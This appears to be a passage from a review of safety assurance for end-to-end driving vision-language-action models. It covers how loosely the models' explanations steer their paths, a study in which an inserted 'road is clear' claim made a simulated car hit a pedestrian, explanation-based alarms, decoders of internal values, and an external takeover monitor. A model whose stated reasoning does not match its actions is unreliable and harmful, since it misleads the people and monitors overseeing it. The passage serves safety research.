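The explanation is weaker evidence of why the model chose a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the explanations of four models to call for a different manoeuvre. Even in the most responsive model, Alpamayo-1.5, this moved the path only about 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger influence in the CARLA simulator. When they inserted a claim that the road was clear, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs, though it still stopped for a car in its lane. They treat their effect sizes as upper bounds because the model had learned from real images, and CARLA's simulated images may have weakened its vision.

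Manalu and colleagues also report that Alpamayo-1.5's path went to the side named in its explanation in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. This figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because they judged direction from the path's end point. As Yu and colleagues point out, a car following a bend can appear to change lanes unless the monitor measures its path relative to the lane.

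A change in the explanation can also serve as an alarm. In *Lost in Fog*, such a change accompanied 65% of the large changes in the planned path, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But *Lost in Fog* found these changes by comparing altered images with clean copies, which a car driving in fog does not have.

Engineers can also read the model's internal values. Cercola and colleagues trained a small decoder to use these values to estimate the distance to the obstacle, then used its estimates in place of the exact position. At the second set of locations, this cut the share of plans entering the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%. However, decoders fitted in CARLA failed in the other simulator, and even after refitting they did not reliably distinguish stopped vehicles from moving ones. Such a decoder restores a perception output, but it is also a new component with its own insufficiencies and triggering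 conditions.

### Whether to keep the component-based chain

The practical argument for separate components is that engineers can test them on recordings. They can count a detector's misses in stored images and use a model of the car to work out which misses lead to a collision, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima did. An end-to-end model's earlier plans change the car's speed, which affects its later plans, so a comparable test needs a simulator or a real road. This makes it much more expensive to run the hundreds of thousands of approaches needed to verify a strict collision limit. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the public safety evidence for such systems still consists mainly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

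However, good results for one component can be misleading. In the braking experiment, most plans ran into the obstacle in scenes where the classifier would have passed almost any test of obstacle detection. Interfaces between components can also cause errors. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her, following a hand-written rule that a jointly trained network doesn't need.

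Safety arguments can also be organised in other ways. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) organises them by the system's functions and by driving scenarios such as changing lanes or reversing, and focuses most on dangerous instructions from users. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adapts categories from manufacturing quality control to an end-to-end vehicle. These divisions help engineers check that an argument is complete, but they do not explain why a particular path was wrong.

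The distinction between perceiving and acting remains useful for choosing a remedy, even where no component boundary matches it. Training on more images of obstacles would be a poor remedy for a model that already represents them but fails to brake. However, engineers have to determine by experiment which of the two failed, because they can't read it from a log as they could with separate components.

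Developers can also put a separate component around the model. *Argus* (2025) describes a monitor that watches an end-to-end system for hazards and takes over when necessary. In tests, it prevented about 64% of safety violations. Any such monitor needs its own information about the surroundings, so the component-based chain applies to it in full.
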